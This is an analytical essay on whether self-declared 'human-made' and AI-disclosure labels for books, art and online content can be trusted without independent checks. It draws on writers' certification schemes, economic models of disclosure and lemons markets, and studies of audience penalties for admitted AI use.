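# Whether self-declared AI-use labels can work without independent verification

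## What do AI-use labels claim, and who checks them?

An AI-use label is a mark or statement that tells the public whether, or how much, artificial intelligence was used to make a work, such as a book, article, photograph, song, film or social media post. The label nearly always refers to generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* reports that the publisher Faber and Faber now stamps "Human Written" on some of its books, that the 2024 horror film *Heretic* carried a notice denying any use of generative AI, and that many photographers post similar denials on their profiles.

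Social media companies mostly ask users to disclose that they used AI, rather than that they didn't. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policy pages of 40 popular platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds had explicit rules on AI-generated content, and disclosure was among the most common subjects. Governments had done less, and when Gao and colleagues wrote, China was the only country whose national rules required labels on every kind of AI-generated content in any public online space.

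Behind most of these labels stands only the word of the person who made the work.

### Admitting, denying and grading

Some AI-use labels, such as "AI-generated" under a video, disclose AI use. Others, such as "No AI was used" on a book jacket, state that people made the work without AI or with only trivial help from it. These are called human-made labels. Nearly all voluntary schemes offer this second kind, and two of them have explained the practical reason. Authortegrity, a certification service for books, told the publishing watchdog blog Writer Beware, for its post *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, that it would ideally find and mark AI-written books. But a voluntary scheme would need the people who generate those books to submit them, and they don't want to. The makers of the free badges at human made.it would also like AI works to be tagged, but they can't force anyone to do it, so they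 offer a badge to everyone else.

An uploader who breaks an AI-disclosure rule stays silent, so nobody can point to a false statement. An author who puts a human-made seal on a novel written by a chatbot has made a false public statement under their own name, which others can later quote. Missing labels are hard to interpret in either case. A video with no AI tag may be all human work, or the uploader may have ignored the rule. Most novels have no human-made seal, so its absence is weak evidence of AI use.

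Some labels give a yes or no, while others use disclosure tiers, which are named categories such as "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher quoted by PetaPixel, favours tiers because software firms have built AI into so many everyday tools that "AI-free" has become hard to define. She has a point, as schemes draw the line for a yes-or-no label in very different places. Authortegrity counted a book as human-authored if a person wrote half of it. The badge scheme Not By AI requires 90%, by the creator's own estimate, and lets AI translation count towards the human share, as its founder Allen Hsu told Dragovic in *Championing Authenticity in the AI Era*. Made by Human gives away badges for several mixtures of human and machine work, and VerifiedHuman has separate standards for writers, musicians, visual artists and voice actors, along with a "Human-AI Spectrum". Similarly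 worded seals on two books may therefore mean quite different things.

### Why the work itself is no guide

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when the buyer can judge them. A shopper can see a tomato's colour before buying it and learn its taste by eating it, but cannot tell at either point whether the farmer sprayed it with synthetic pesticide. A quality that buyers cannot check even after using the product is called a credence attribute. Organic food is the usual example. The word "organic" refers to a way of farming, and an organic tomato can look and taste the same as any other, so people who pay more for it must take the claim on trust.

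AI use in a finished work is much the same. Someone who finishes a novel knows whether they enjoyed it, but not whether the novelist wrote the sentences or prompted a chatbot for them. Esme Dennys, founder of the certifier Books By People, says that "readers can no longer be sure" which they are reading. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the evidence supports her. Writer Beware cites 2023 research from Stanford University in which people told human text from AI text about half the time, roughly what they would achieve by guessing. AI models have become better writers since then.

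This also hurts honest makers. The photographer Robert Wilson told PetaPixel that online sceptics had wrongly dismissed one of his shoots as AI. He could not clear his name by pointing to the pictures, because their origin was in doubt. Process evidence, such as drafts, version histories, logs and interviews, could help by showing how somebody made a work. Similarly, an organic inspector learns more from a farm and its records than from a tomato. This similarity is the main reason the long history of organic and environmental labels is a useful guide to AI-use labels, which have hardly any history of their own.

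### Three levels of checking

The Writers' Union of Canada launched a "Human Authored" label in late November 2026. *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), a newsletter by one of the people who built the programme, reports that one of the first questions was how the union would verify that authors used the label honestly. Across the field, labels are checked by the producer, a business partner or an independent body.

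A self-declaration is a producer's claim about their own work that nobody else checks before publication. It costs almost nothing to make, and the producer knows the facts better than any inspector could. But the producer also has the most to gain from a false claim.

A business partner is the platform, publisher, distributor or shop through which the work reaches the public. Unlike readers, partners can turn a work away or drop a supplier, but they do not always check carefully. Under Microsoft's *MSN AI content policy*, outlets that supply the MSN site may draft with AI tools if people oversee and edit the result, and every partner must guarantee by contract that it will send no unreviewed AI content. The contract gives Microsoft grounds to act if it catches a breach, but at publication Microsoft is still relying on the supplier's promise. In music, *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can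 Check Yet* (2026), a guest article on the industry site Hypebot, argued that "human-first" labels would remain marketing until the industry had a neutral standard and distributors enforced disclosure.

A month later the same site ran Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026), which argued for an independently run system instead. Under this approach, called audited certification, an independent body examines evidence before it allows the label to be used. The body can certify a single work or a whole firm. ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* describes a scheme from two media-auditing organisations that certifies whole firms. It covers how a media company uses AI in general, so readers cannot learn from it how a particular article was made.

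Checkers also vary in how independent they are. To keep Winston AI's *HUMN-1* badge, a website must submit to a monthly audit of ten randomly chosen posts. Winston AI is a third party in that it did not write the posts, but it sells both the badge and AI-detection software, and its customers are the sites it audits.

Makers of environmental labels faced the same question decades ago, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sorted their labels into three types:

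- **Type I**, under the standard ISO 14024, is a label that an impartial third party awards to products which meet a set of environmental criteria covering the product's whole life cycle.
- **Type II**, under ISO 14021, is the manufacturer's own claim, often about a single feature such as recycled content.
- **Type III**, under ISO 14025, is closer to a nutrition panel. The manufacturer publishes measured data in a fixed format, an outside verifier checks the figures, and the reader, usually another business, draws the conclusions.

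Organic labels do not quite fit any of these types, because they cover one sector and one kind of impact. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) calls them "Type I-like". An independently audited seal certifying that a book is human-made would belong in the same category.

Type II is the most relevant type for AI, since most AI-use labels are self-declarations. Environmental self-declarations have a shared standard, ISO 14021. ISO's brochure *Environmental labels* explains that where no scheme exists to verify claims, firms need a way to show that their own information is reliable, which the standard is meant to provide. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the standard includes a general method for evaluating and verifying such claims. ANSI also warns that unverified claims can benefit the firms that make them while deceiving customers, so the standard doesn't fully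 solve the problem, but a company that follows it must have evidence for its claims. The free human-made badges have no comparable shared standard.

Type III has almost no parallel among AI-use labels yet. Perhaps the nearest is the paid version of Not By AI, whose users upload hand-drawn drafts, Photoshop layers and mood boards to show audiences how they made the work. Hsu says his organisation does not vet the content, so audiences get the evidence without independent verification.

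### The schemes of 2026

In March 2026 BBC News counted at least eight initiatives offering labels like "Proudly Human" and "No AI Was Used", PetaPixel reported. Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion* describes them as competing for the kind of worldwide recognition that the Fair Trade mark has. Eight is a low count, partly because it can hardly include every free icon pack. HINOKODO's *Human Made*, a download page for one such pack, links to two more.

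Some AI-use labels are free, and nobody checks them before publication. Anyone can download HINOKODO's icon, whose maker asks people to use it "in good faith", and nobody keeps a list of who has done so. human made.it also offers free badges, and a reader who suspects misuse can fill in a form.

Other schemes ask for a signature, a fee or an entry in a register. Authors who join the Authenticity Initiative make a pledge and pay $50 a year for a seal. Its founder told Writer Beware that she looks for a genuine social media presence and checks that the books are on sale, but does not run them through an AI detector. If someone reports an author, she investigates, and a proven offender loses the seal. The scheme's promised catalogue of pledges had still not appeared by January 2026. AI-Free, which launched its service in March 2025, has creators fill in a survey, upload part of the work and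 sign a declaration. AI-Free (2025) advertised a certificate "within minutes". According to its published standards, it relies on the creator's honesty. Digital Camera World's *Photographers can now get an "AI-free" badge showing that work is human-made* points out that AI-Free does not even ask photographers for the unedited camera file, an obvious thing to compare with the finished picture.

AI-Free also enters each certificate in a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is very hard to alter, according to FE News' *Addressing the AI Slop Crisis*. This protects the record from tampering but does not show whether the creator's declaration was true. The best-known register of this kind is the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification*, a seal for books based on a signed licence agreement.

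Other schemes test the text itself. Verify My Writing runs a manuscript through the AI detector Pangram and offers a "Certified Human Written" seal to any text that scores 95 or above. According to Writer Beware, the scan costs up to $90 and the certificates another $10. The seal's reliability depends on the detector's accuracy rather than the author's honesty.

The more expensive checks are audits in which people look at how the author worked. Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* promises publishers a review of each title's manuscript history, and Proudly Human, in a release that AAP carried, likens its certification to organic and fair-trade schemes. Books By People has also applied for a certification mark, which is a trademark that others may use only if they meet its owner's standard. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/028* (2026)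 published the application in July 2026 along with a notice that the office had provisionally accepted the rules for using the mark. The office decides whether to accept the rules but does not read the books, and a certification mark's rules can require either an audit or only a signature.

Schemes at nearly every step of this range use the word "certified" or "certificate", from those that ask for a declaration that takes minutes to those that review an author's drafts. Writer Beware thinks this makes honour-system seals inherently deceptive, because the public will assume an objective check "rather than just a pinkie swear". That seems too strong where a scheme is open about its method, as AI-Free is, but very few people who see a seal on a cover will look up its terms.

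### Three tests of a label

Whether a label works is really several questions, and a scheme can do well on one and badly on another.

The labels have to be true, which means that a work carrying one must meet the label's definition and, where a rule requires disclosure, that every work that ought to carry a label has one. This is the hardest thing to measure for a credence attribute, because an investigator needs evidence beyond the labels and the works to find out how many labels are false.

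Readers must also be able to use the labels to tell works apart, and even true labels can fail at this. Amna Khan, a consumer researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the BBC that competing definitions of "human-made" are already confusing people. If only a few human authors use a seal, readers can infer almost nothing from its absence. Readers also need to know how much checking took place, since those who mistake a pledge for an audit will trust it too much.

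Finally, honest producers have to gain from using labels, so the label premium (the extra sales, price or esteem a label brings) has to exceed the fee and the trouble. Writer Beware doubted in 2023 that there was much of a premium, noting that audiobook listeners did not seem to avoid machine narration. The premium may well be negative for a label that admits AI use, which would leave honest producers worse off. Any premium on human-made labels goes to everyone who displays one, including, where nobody checks, producers who lied to get it.

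## When does a producer have reason to label truthfully?

Economists have long studied how dishonest sellers share in the rewards of honest ones. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to show how a market can be ruined when buyers can't judge quality.

### Lemons and credence goods

A buyer cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one, or "lemon", so the two sell for the same price. Owners of lemons are happy to sell at that price, but it is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars left on sale are then worse on average, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at any price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average quality on offer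 is p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to buyers, so no car sells at any price.

Akerlof counted the loss of honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose. Suppose, for illustration, that readers would pay $12 for a novel they knew a person had written and $4 for one they knew a chatbot had written, and that half of all "human-made" seals are false. A reader who knows this will pay $8 for a book with a seal. A novelist who needs $9 a copy to keep writing gives up, even though readers would have paid $12 if they had known a person wrote the book.

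Akerlof's car owner learns the truth after driving for a while. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for products whose buyers never do. The hope of repeat business keeps many wine merchants honest, because they lose customers if they sell bad bottles. But the reader of a falsely labelled novel may love it and buy the next one, so repeat business does not discourage the lie, and somebody other than the customer has to discover it.

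### Why checkable claims spread

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to expect sellers to reveal the truth about their goods even when no rule requires it. Their argument applies to claims that buyers can verify, so a seller can stay silent but cannot lie.

Suppose five novelists wrote 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and none of their latest books themselves, and each can prove the figure at no cost. If all five stay silent, readers assume the average, 50%, so the novelists at 100% and 75% do better by proving their figures. Readers can then work out that the remaining three average 25%, so the novelist at 50% proves theirs as well, and then the one at 25% does too. The last novelist can stay silent, but readers now know that this novelist wrote none of the book.

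The argument requires proof to be cheap. A novelist whose audit would cost more than readers would add to the price will sensibly stay silent, and readers can then no longer treat silence as an admission. Readers also have to notice that a label is missing. Above all, the argument depends on verification. Without it, the novelist who wrote none of the book can claim 100% as easily as the one who wrote all of it. All five then claim 100%, so readers learn nothing and go back to assuming 50%. The market can then fail in the way Akerlof described for used cars. Readers learn something from an unchecked label only if a false one harms its user more than a true one.

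### What a false label has to cost

That cost can come afterwards, if somebody exposes the lie. Let g be the label premium that a false label would bring, q the chance of exposure, and L everything the producer loses on exposure, including any of the premium they have to hand back. A false label does not pay if

g < q × L.

If an author would gain 2,000 from a false human-made seal and lose 10,000 on exposure, lying loses money on average when the chance of exposure is above 20%. At a 5% chance, the loss would have to exceed 40,000 to make lying unprofitable, and at 1% it would have to exceed 200,000. Many authors would not lie even when it was profitable. The temptation also depends on the author's own estimate of the chance of exposure, which may be far from the true one.

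Some honour-system schemes can do little to an offender beyond withdrawing the seal. An author who loses a seal but keeps the money it earned is no worse off than one who never had it, so that sanction alone makes L zero and the condition can never hold. Any deterrence has to come from other losses, such as refunds, broken contracts, legal penalties or a damaged reputation. An established novelist has a good deal to lose, but someone who publishes generated novels under a string of pen names can drop one and start another. I expect false labels to come disproportionately from people in the latter position, because a self-declaration scheme is least able to deter them.

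A producer can also earn the label by doing the work without AI, so lying is the best option only if the expected loss, q × L, is smaller than both the premium and the cost that AI saves. An author who used a chatbot to save 500 on editing would do better to pay an editor once q × L passes 500. If the loss is 10,000, that happens at a 5% chance of exposure. Someone who generated a whole novel in an afternoon has saved a year's work, so only the premium limits the expected loss worth risking. Modest enforcement can therefore deter light users of AI without deterring people who generate whole works.

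### A model of disclosure on a platform

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) builds similar reasoning into a model of a platform such as YouTube that requires creators to label AI content and uses an imperfect detector to catch those who don't. Each creator publishes one item, which earns money in proportion to how much viewers value it, and keeps a share 1 − r after the platform takes its commission r. An item made without AI has quality 1 and costs c to make. An AI item has quality v and costs δc, where δ is between 0 and 1.

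Viewers who see an AI label value the item at a fraction f of its quality. Creators differ in f, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. It might be low for a memoirist and high for somebody who posts explanatory diagrams. The detector classifies an item correctly with probability β. If it exposes hidden AI use, viewers mark the item down again, to a fraction k of its labelled value, and the platform imposes a penalty p. The creator has three strategies:

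| Strategy | Creator's payoff |
|---|---|
| Use no AI | (1 − r) − c |
| Use AI and conceal it | (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc |
| Use AI and disclose it | (1 − r)fv − δc |

Disclosure brings a certain fv. Concealment is a gamble that brings the full v if the detector misses the item and fkv − p if it does not. Commission and production cost are the same for both, so they drop out of the comparison, and the creator is indifferent when fv = β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v. Solving for f gives the cutoff between concealing and disclosing:

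f₂ = (v − (p + v)β) / (v − kvβ).

An AI user does better to disclose if the audience's tolerance is above f₂ and to conceal if it is below. The same equation can also be written as (1 − β)(1 − f)v = β[(1 − k)fv + p]. The left side is the chance of escaping exposure times the gain from hiding, and the right side is the chance of exposure times the resulting loss. This is the earlier condition, except that a creator who is exposed now loses the gain from hiding.

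Suppose AI content is as good as human content (v = 1), a detector is right 60% of the time (β = 0.6), and viewers value an exposed item at 80% of its labelled value (k = 0.8). With no penalty, the cutoff is 0.4/0.52, about 0.77, so every AI user whose item would lose more than 23% of its value if labelled prefers to hide. A penalty of 0.5, half of what a human-made item earns, lowers the cutoff to 0.1/0.52, about 0.19. At a penalty of two-thirds, the cutoff reaches zero and nobody gains by hiding.

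A detector this weak can deter lying in the model partly because Wu and colleagues assume that human creators can clear themselves through a free appeal. With β = 0.6, the detector also misjudges 40% of the honest human work it examines. Real appeals take time and sometimes fail, so a stiff penalty would also punish many honest people, and a platform could not use it as an easy substitute for accurate detection.

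Wu and colleagues find that mandatory disclosure is most profitable for a platform only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. If AI content is poor, the rule mainly discourages creators from using AI and adds little to engagement. If AI content is very good, labels reduce the value of popular work. Suppose creators keep 70% of revenue, human work costs them 0.5, AI halves this cost, and the other values are as before. On the paper's formulas, about 40% of creators use no AI without the rule. With the rule, a penalty of only 0.11 ends concealment, because the creators with the least tolerant audiences would rather give up AI than hide it. About 64% then use no AI and the rest disclose. The platform's profit rises by about 5% and creators' total profit falls by about 11%.

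Wu and colleagues prove as a general result that mandatory disclosure reduces creators' total profit. Under the rule, viewers discount the work of everyone who discloses, whereas before they discounted only the work of those whom the detector caught. The rule always reduces the amount of unlabelled AI content, but it raises the average quality of the platform's content only if AI work is worse than human work.

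The platform also has less reason to enforce labeling rules as AI improves. Once AI content is good enough, the most profitable penalty is zero, and beyond a certain quality a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit. A business partner that can check labels well may therefore have good commercial reasons not to.

### What does admitting AI use cost?

A producer's temptation to conceal AI use depends heavily on how audiences treat people who admit to it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that both voluntary and compulsory disclosure lower trust in the person who used AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to an account from their own university (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned of AI grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18%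 when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, did not prevent the drop. Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use, which supports the Wu model's extra discount on exposed work.

For creative writing the penalty looks smaller. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people and found that readers gave a text lower ratings when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, and none of the researchers' attempts to reduce the penalty worked reliably. They finished collecting data in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

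Ratings are not revenue, but if a 6% markdown in ratings meant roughly a 6% loss of revenue, f would be about 0.94. That is well above the 0.77 cutoff, so a writer would disclose even without a penalty, as long as the chance of exposure was 60%. Wu and colleagues consider only detectors that do better than chance. If the chance of exposure were 10%, as it might easily be where nobody checks, the same formula would put the no-penalty cutoff at 0.98, and the same writer would gain by hiding. Schilke and Reimann point out in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* that this kind of audience penalty rewards concealment and falls selectively on those who comply.

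Audiences who rate AI work lower may not pay less for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of the same GPT-4 story, telling half of them that ChatGPT had written it and letting the rest believe the novelist Jason Brown had. The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. But the two groups offered almost the same amount when asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, or how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Even the 36.6% who said they would have paid more for a human author offered no more.

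Conlon and Schwardmann's *Creative destruction* (2026) found much the same with computer games. Players offered about 7 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones when they did not know which was which, and 6 cents more when they did, a statistically negligible difference. They correctly recalled who had designed 92.8% of the games, so most had registered the information. But the people who made the "human-designed" games had worked with an AI coding agent, so neither kind would have qualified for most human-made seals.

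A study of a platform where people spend real money points the other way. In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began to require creators to explain how their projects use AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared AI projects with others before and after the change, and estimate that the rule cut the funds AI projects raised by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. Projects that used more AI lost more. Losses were smaller when disclosures were detailed and sounded authentic, and larger when they were gushing. In the Wu model a 40% markdown puts f at 0.60, below the no-penalty cutoff of 0.77, so these creators would have reason to hide their AI use unless the penalty exceeded about 0.15. They would also have reason to understate how much AI they used.

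I think timing explains much of the gap between these results. Abel and Johnson's readers had already read half the story and Conlon and Schwardmann's players had already tried the game, so they could judge the product itself. Kickstarter's backers pay for something that does not exist yet, and in Wang and Liang's follow-up experiments greater AI involvement made people doubt the creator's competence. Book buyers are somewhere in between, with a cover, a blurb and perhaps a sample chapter to judge. Abel and Johnson caution that their result may not extend to a reader's decision to start a story. Admitting AI use probably hurts producers mostly before the audience has seen much of the work.

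### When silence breaks no rule

Under a disclosure rule, a producer who uses AI must either admit it or break the rule. Where the only label is a voluntary human-made seal, the producer can leave the work unlabelled without any risk. The gain from lying is then the difference in earnings between sealed and unlabelled works. Under a disclosure rule, it is the difference in earnings between unlabelled works and those labelled as AI-made.

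Most of the experiments compare human authorship with admitted AI authorship, but a producer deciding whether to label needs to know how labelled work compares with unlabelled work. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) included that comparison, showing 254 people a very short story by Claude under a human byline, an AI byline or no byline. The average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, differences small enough to be chance. Estimates of the time the author had spent differed much more, with typical answers of 148 minutes for the human byline, 6 for the AI byline and 75 for no byline. Readers seem to have treated the unlabelled story as probably human, so a human-made seal would add little. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human work, but Abel and Johnson's readers said similar things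 and then did not pay.

The value of a seal therefore depends on what readers assume about works without one, and that can change. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon as a market where readers can suspect any title because they can't verify where it came from. The hypothetical readers above pay $12 for a human novel and $4 for a chatbot's. If they think one unlabelled novel in ten is AI-written, they will pay $11.20 for an unlabelled book, and a seal they trust adds 80 cents. If they think three in four are AI-written, the unlabelled price falls to $6 and the seal adds $6. On 1,000 copies, the gain from a false seal rises from $800 to $6,000. If exposure would cost the producer $10,000, the chance of exposure needed to deter a false seal rises from 8% to 60%.

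The same thing happens if a seal for human-written books catches on. Once most human novelists display it, the books without it are mostly AI-written, so their authors have much more to gain from using it falsely.

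## Why do some writers' organisations rely on signed declarations?

The Authors Guild, a professional association of American writers, launched its Human Authored seal in January 2025. Writer Beware reports that Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, had already admitted that the Guild could not check authors' statements in advance. The UK's Society of Authors and the Writers' Union of Canada have since started schemes that also depend on the author's signature.

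Rasenberger defended this choice in a letter to the publishing analyst Jane Friedman. Friedman's *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* records that the Guild would prefer a law requiring publishers to label AI-generated books. Congress has not passed one, and Amazon asks authors to disclose AI use but does not publish their answers. Some members therefore asked the Guild for a way to tell readers that they had not used AI, and they would still have none if it had waited for a reliable test.

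### How the Authors Guild's scheme works

An author must first prove their identity. The Guild verifies its members when they join. Non-members go through Veriff, an online identity-checking service, and pay $10 per title. The author then enters the book's details and signs a licence for that title, warranting that people wrote the text apart from trivial AI use. By giving this warranty, the author accepts liability if the statement is false. If a book has several authors, each must sign.

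The Guild then issues a registration number and lists the title in a searchable public database. The author can print the seal on the cover and use it in marketing. Publishers Weekly reports that one person may register only ten titles a year without special permission, and that publishers can buy certifications in bulk.

Anyone who uses the seal without a licence infringes a trademark and may be committing consumer fraud, according to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*. An author who signs falsely also breaches the licence. Writer Beware found a clause in the licence that lets the Guild make such an author notify distributors and customers.

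The identity check deals with disposable pen names, because the Guild will have each person's legal identity. Rasenberger also expects the fee and paperwork to put off scammers, who she thinks avoid effort. Friedman is more worried about established authors who use AI and don't quite admit it. The identity check doesn't stop them, because their identities are real.

### Who has signed up?

By March 2026, when the Guild opened the scheme to non-members, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles. That is roughly one in five of the Guild's members, who numbered about 15,000 in October 2024, according to a Marketplace report that Currier quotes. The British scheme began in March 2026, and six months later Dillon (2026), in *Human Authored*, counted more than 2,000 books and over 1,400 authors, about 11% of the 12,500 members the Society of Authors claims. The Canadian union has almost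 3,000 members, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), and close to 100 had registered by the morning after the launch.

This is a decent start for voluntary schemes, especially since some members will have had no recent book to register. But most members haven't signed up, so a missing seal is still weak evidence of AI use.

The British and Canadian schemes are narrower than the American one. Both are for members only, although the Society of Authors hopes to admit others later. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* accepts only books published since 2020, on the grounds that machine-written books hardly existed before then. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the union gives no individual advice, so authors must decide for themselves whether a book qualifies.

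The Society of Authors also uses its scheme to press the government for labelling laws. A long list of signatures helps with that even if few book buyers notice the logo and nobody knows how many of the declarations are true.

### Is a book contract a fair comparison?

When critics say the Guild runs an honour system, its main reply is that publishing already works this way. Authors who sign a book deal warrant that the work is their own and that its facts are accurate to the best of their knowledge. Publishers rely on the author's liability instead of verifying these statements before signing, and the Guild points out that nobody dismisses such contracts as an honour system.

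Breaking a warranty about AI use may carry similar penalties to breaking one about plagiarism or libel, but it is much less likely to be exposed. If a novelist copies another writer's book, that writer has a strong motive to complain and can compare the two texts. If a biographer libels someone, the victim will probably hear of it. When a novelist uses a chatbot's sentences, there is no comparable victim to complain, and the clearest evidence is probably in the novelist's own chat history.

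Publishers also use warranties differently, to settle who pays if there is trouble rather than to certify to readers that a book is original. Austrian publishers have taken the same approach to AI. Entangled Text reports that they rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use.

Even between author and publisher, the promise may not be working well. Friedman talked to small presses that had run their contracted authors' manuscripts through the AI detector Pangram. Her hunch was that 25% to 50% of nonfiction works now contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. That estimate depends on a detector, and some of the contracts may have allowed AI. But if she is even roughly right, a signature deters far fewer people than the Guild assumes.

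A better argument for the signature is that the chance of exposure may rise with time. The blogger dynomight, in *Blink if you're human*, guarantees that every word on the blog is typed by hand and argues that the guarantee is itself evidence. Detectors will very probably improve, so anyone who lies now risks exposure later. This argument works well for books, because the text stays in circulation for decades and the Guild's database preserves the claim. It is weaker for authors who only want a year's sales, or whose AI use was too light for any future detector to find.

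### Would anyone enforce it?

Rasenberger thinks few authors will risk liability of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for a seal. If the loss were $200,000, even a small chance of being caught would be enough to deter them. A false seal that brought in $6,000 would lose money on average once that chance passed 3%.

But someone has to bring the case, and Rasenberger says that any lawsuit would cost six figures or more and that the Guild, a non-profit, has no fund for litigation. It plans to build one from registration fees. The identity check takes about $2 of each $10 fee, so the Guild would need about 12,500 paid registrations to raise $100,000, even if it spent nothing on staff or software. Members pay nothing, and until March 2026 only members could register. The Guild can take some cheaper steps, such as sending warning letters or asking Amazon to take down a book.

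These cheap measures work best against people who copy the logo without registering, because a reader can search the database, find no entry and report the book. An author who registers a novel written by a chatbot gets a valid registration number and a database entry, so the same search makes the book look more trustworthy.

Rasenberger's letter and the Guild's FAQ both describe the Guild's enforcement against authors in the future tense, and neither gives an example of a case. Dillon's six-month account of the British scheme mentions no withdrawn seals either. Perhaps nobody has lied, but without checks the record would look much the same if a few hundred people had.

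A video game provides a clearer case of a false declaration. When Sandfall Interactive entered *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* for the Indie Game Awards, which bar generative AI, its representative agreed that the studio had used none, according to the organisers' statement in GamesRadar+'s *Clair Obscur*. Kotaku's *Clair Obscur* reports the organisers as saying that the studio did not admit using it until the day of the ceremony, 18 December 2025. The game won two awards that day, and two days later the organisers gave them to the runners-up. Evidence of AI use had by then been public for eight months. The A.V. Club reports that screenshots from around the game's launch in April showed posters with AI-generated text and images, which the studio quietly removed.

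The representative may have lied, or may not have known about a few posters. Authors can be in the same position. Writer Beware recalls a cover artist who swore that a piece of art was made without AI, but had lied. An author who trusted the artist would have repeated the false claim in good faith.

The organisers could take back only what the declaration had helped to win, which is a weak deterrent. Sandfall also had some bad press, but the game went on to win Game of the Year and four other D.I.C.E. awards in February 2026 (Crecente, 2026, *Clair Obscur*).

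An author can lose more over mere suspicion, because a publisher has far more power over an author than an awards jury has over a successful studio. *Should we label books as written by humans?* (Waring, 2026) reports that Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* from future publication over concerns that she had used AI, which Ballard denies.

### Who would checks hurt?

The Guild also argues that it has no fair way to check. It knows of no reliable test for AI text, and Rasenberger says it will adopt a detector only when one can be trusted not to flag human writing. This is a serious objection for an organisation that exists to defend writers. A detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of human-written books would produce about 50 false accusations for every 5,000 it checked, mostly against the Guild's own members.

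Detectors also miss AI use that an author could disclose. African Tech Roundup's *The badge says "fully human"* describes its writer's use of four AI tools on an article that Pangram then rated 100% human. A declaration can cover AI use in research, outlining and editing, which may leave no trace in the finished text.

This is a good argument against letting software decide who gets a seal, but a weaker one against any checking at all. The Guild could require authors to keep their drafts and ask for them only after a serious complaint. That would make lying riskier without burdening nearly all other authors. Its FAQ doesn't mention such a requirement. Even the small Authenticity Initiative told Writer Beware that it would ask a reported author for proof of copyright.

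John Degen, who helped build the Canadian scheme, also objects to how people use detectors. In The Book (and Bird) Room he describes a "gotcha" trend in which people secretly feed other writers' work into detectors and publicise the results. He says much of this has targeted emerging authors of colour who have won prizes or sought-after contracts. He gives no names or figures, so this is one well-placed person's impression.

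Requiring proof would be hardest on newcomers. Dynomight's first piece of evidence is that the blog existed before AI could write blog posts. Authortegrity, which has since gone on hold, planned to check whether an author had published books before 2022. A first-time novelist has no such record. Audits also cost money. According to The Paris End, the certifier Proudly Human charges $99, which matters more to a beginner than to a bestselling author.

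A declaration does not protect newcomers from suspicion. According to wpmcneill's *Aura Farming*, Substack now lets any reader scan a post with Pangram, and a writer who opts out gets a notice that detection is unavailable. An accused beginner can point to a signed declaration, but a liar would have signed one too. Drafts that an outsider had examined would help much more. The British and Canadian schemes also admit only members, so some writers can't even sign.

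### A promise to readers

Degen registered his own crime novel, *Seldom Seen Road*, under the British scheme. He says he has years of drafts to support his declaration but has no interest in showing them. He writes that the declaration is "not about proof. It's about a promise" that he makes directly to his readers, who can decide whether to trust his word.

Degen's argument is a reasonable account of what happens between an author and readers who know them. But a stranger who picks up the book in a shop knows only the logo, which does not look like a promise. The American version carries the words "Certifying Human Creativity in an AI World". Even book journalists can misread it. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reported that authors submit their work for third-party verification, but non-members actually submit their identity documents.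 A logo that read "The author promises that a person wrote this book" would fit Degen's argument better and mislead fewer people.

Friedman, who has a marketing partnership with the Guild, considers certification meaningless without some independent verification. Australian Catholic University's *Australia’s former Chief Scientist says AI a threat to human creativity* reports that Alan Finkel, the former chief scientist, goes further, arguing that all responsible creators should be willing to prove that a human made their work. Finkel leads Proudly Human, so he has a commercial interest in creators accepting this argument. Degen has the drafts but refuses on principle to offer such proof, so he would be irresponsible by Finkel's standard.

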